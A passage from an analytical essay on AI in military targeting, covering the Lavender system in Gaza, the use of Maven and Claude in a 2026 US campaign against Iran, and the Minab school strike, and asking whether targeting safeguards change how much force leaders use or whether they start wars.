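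Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male. At that pace, one reviewer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The officers also said that in the first weeks commanders would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

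The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, denied that it was a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said officers weighed the expected civilian harm before each strike. The accounts differ on what it meant for someone to appear in the database, how much checking followed, and whether commanders used fixed allowances for civilian deaths.

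Later reporting partly supports the officers' account of the allowances. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the attack but said that it still followed the law. Records of how long analysts spent on each target could settle much of the remaining dispute, but Israel has not released them.

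Abraham's sources also said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct, and that the army then approved the system for wide use. If this is true, it is direct evidence that a favourable accuracy test can speed up the use of targeting AI in war. A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. The check also measured only whether Lavender picked the right people, not how many relatives and neighbours would die in attacks on them.

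But Israel's leaders had decided on a large war before anyone ran that check, and commanders issued orders raising the number of civilian deaths they would tolerate. If machines had proposed fewer targets, the air force might have made fewer strikes, or it might have made as many with poorer intelligence. Neither the military's statements nor the officers' testimony shows which would have happened.

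### Maven and Claude in Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026, the day after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System, and Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, used it.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a targeting system that combined Maven with Claude. Maven drew on intercepted communications, images and radar, and suggested which unit should attack a target and from which direction. With Claude added, commanders could request a list of targets, such as missile batteries, in order of importance. After an attack, the system could use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

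Accounts differ on how large a role Claude played in choosing targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the opening strikes followed months and in some cases years of planning, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. If so, many of the first day's targets were on file before the war, and the software may mainly have sorted them and matched them with weapons.

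Caine's figures, two editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and a White House count cited by Klare show how the pace changed:

| Day of the campaign | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 13 | about 6,000 | about 420 |
| 29 | more than 11,000 | about 310 |
| 38 | more than 13,000 | about 220 |

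Kane and Chaudhry estimate that the opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If AI had doubled the number of strikes, each would have had to do half as much harm to keep the total from rising. But the pace fell steadily even though Maven could produce new target lists within minutes, so the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets probably limited the number of strikes. A faster campaign might also hit the same targets sooner without hitting more of them.

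Officials described the system as an aid to human judgment. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Officers supposedly reviewed every target before anyone ordered a strike. The Pentagon has not published the review times, and they cannot be calculated from the rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, because many teams worked in parallel and some had studied their targets long before.

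### The school at Minab

On the first morning, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. An early American assessment found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

The site had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base, and American records still listed it as military. Press reports on the Pentagon's inquiry identify several chances to catch the mistake:

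- An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder.
- Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, but reviewers who saw only outdated information had little reason for doubt.
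- The Pentagon's target-development software warned that intelligence was out of date, and officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency", three sources told CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account.
- Hundreds of new locations joined the lists of possible targets in the weeks before the war, which left reviewers with far more to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* attributes this to the Washington Post.

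Reports differ on the part AI played in the strike on the Iranian school. In March, officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that the inquiry blamed old intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). These explanations overlap, because relying too much on AI is itself a human error. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but the inquiry was still unpublished, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

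If CNN's sources are right, a safeguard detected the danger and people in a hurry overrode it. That is not risk compensation, because the pressure for speed came first and made the safeguard useless. The administration also did not rely on a reputation for restraint to justify the campaign. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* quotes Hegseth promising "no stupid rules of engagement".

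The disaster did not slow deployment either. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon did not add evaluators, trained staff or lawyers to match. If proven safety were driving adoption, one would expect a pause after the disaster. Officials instead expanded the use of AI before the inquiry had settled whether it was at fault, though they could reply that nobody had shown that it was.

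### Software that protects civilians

Minab is also a good argument for using more AI. Software is well suited to comparing old and new satellite images for a wall or a playground, which people find tedious. A program that searched every intelligence database might have found the 2019 note. Central Command seems to have drawn this lesson. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, it has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

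The value of such tools depends on how officers respond to their warnings. Suppose software correctly flags 90 per cent of the schools and hospitals on a target list, but hurried officers dismiss half the warnings. It then prevents 45 per cent of those mistakes, and the break-even increase in strikes falls from 900 to about 82 per cent. A stronger design would block approval of a strike until a named person had confirmed the site's present use from recent evidence. That would slow the campaign when commanders most want speed, so whether they accepted it would be a fair test of how much they value the safeguard.

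Defenders of safer targeting can also cite evidence from Pakistan. Lushenko, one of the three researchers who studied the near-certainty rule, argues that it protected civilians without making America less secure. If he is right, strict limits are compatible with effective force. The evidence about security is weaker than the evidence about civilians, because nobody can observe what effects the strikes prevented by the rule would have had.

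Commanders in all these wars had strong reasons to strike, regardless of their safeguards. Obama was pursuing al-Qaeda, Israel had just suffered the deadliest attack in its history, and American planners had been preparing targets in Iran for years. Those motives would have existed without the accuracy claims, but commanders might have chosen different targets, and the number of civilians killed at each might have been different.

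### Starting a war

Almost all of this evidence concerns how much force armies use during a campaign. Much less of it bears on whether safeguards make leaders more willing to start one.

Drones made it easier for the United States to continue and enlarge its campaigns in Yemen and Somalia, but those campaigns began with other weapons. Obama's first strike in Yemen, in 2009, used cluster munitions and killed 55 people, and New America classes it as a missile attack, not a drone strike. In Somalia, American gunships and special forces began fighting in 2007, four years before the first drone strike. This order of events does not fit the theory well, even though drones seem the most likely case for it, since Obama used them in countries where the United States was not openly at war.

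No published record shows that Trump attacked Iran because Maven or its human checks made war look less deadly for civilians. To find out, historians would need the advice he received beforehand, including the predicted civilian deaths and whether anyone dropped their objections after hearing about the targeting system.

AI could also directly influence the decision to go to war, by estimating the chances of victory or escalation. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, concedes that software might correct leaders' habit of expecting quick and easy wars, since it feels no anger or desire for revenge. But he argues that past data are a poor guide because "success" means something different in every war, and that morale and luck are hard to measure. Before NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, for example, a program would probably have correctly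 predicted a swift military victory, but the country collapsed afterwards. Even if every weapon worked as promised, a leader reassured by such a forecast might start a war that a more doubtful leader would have avoided.
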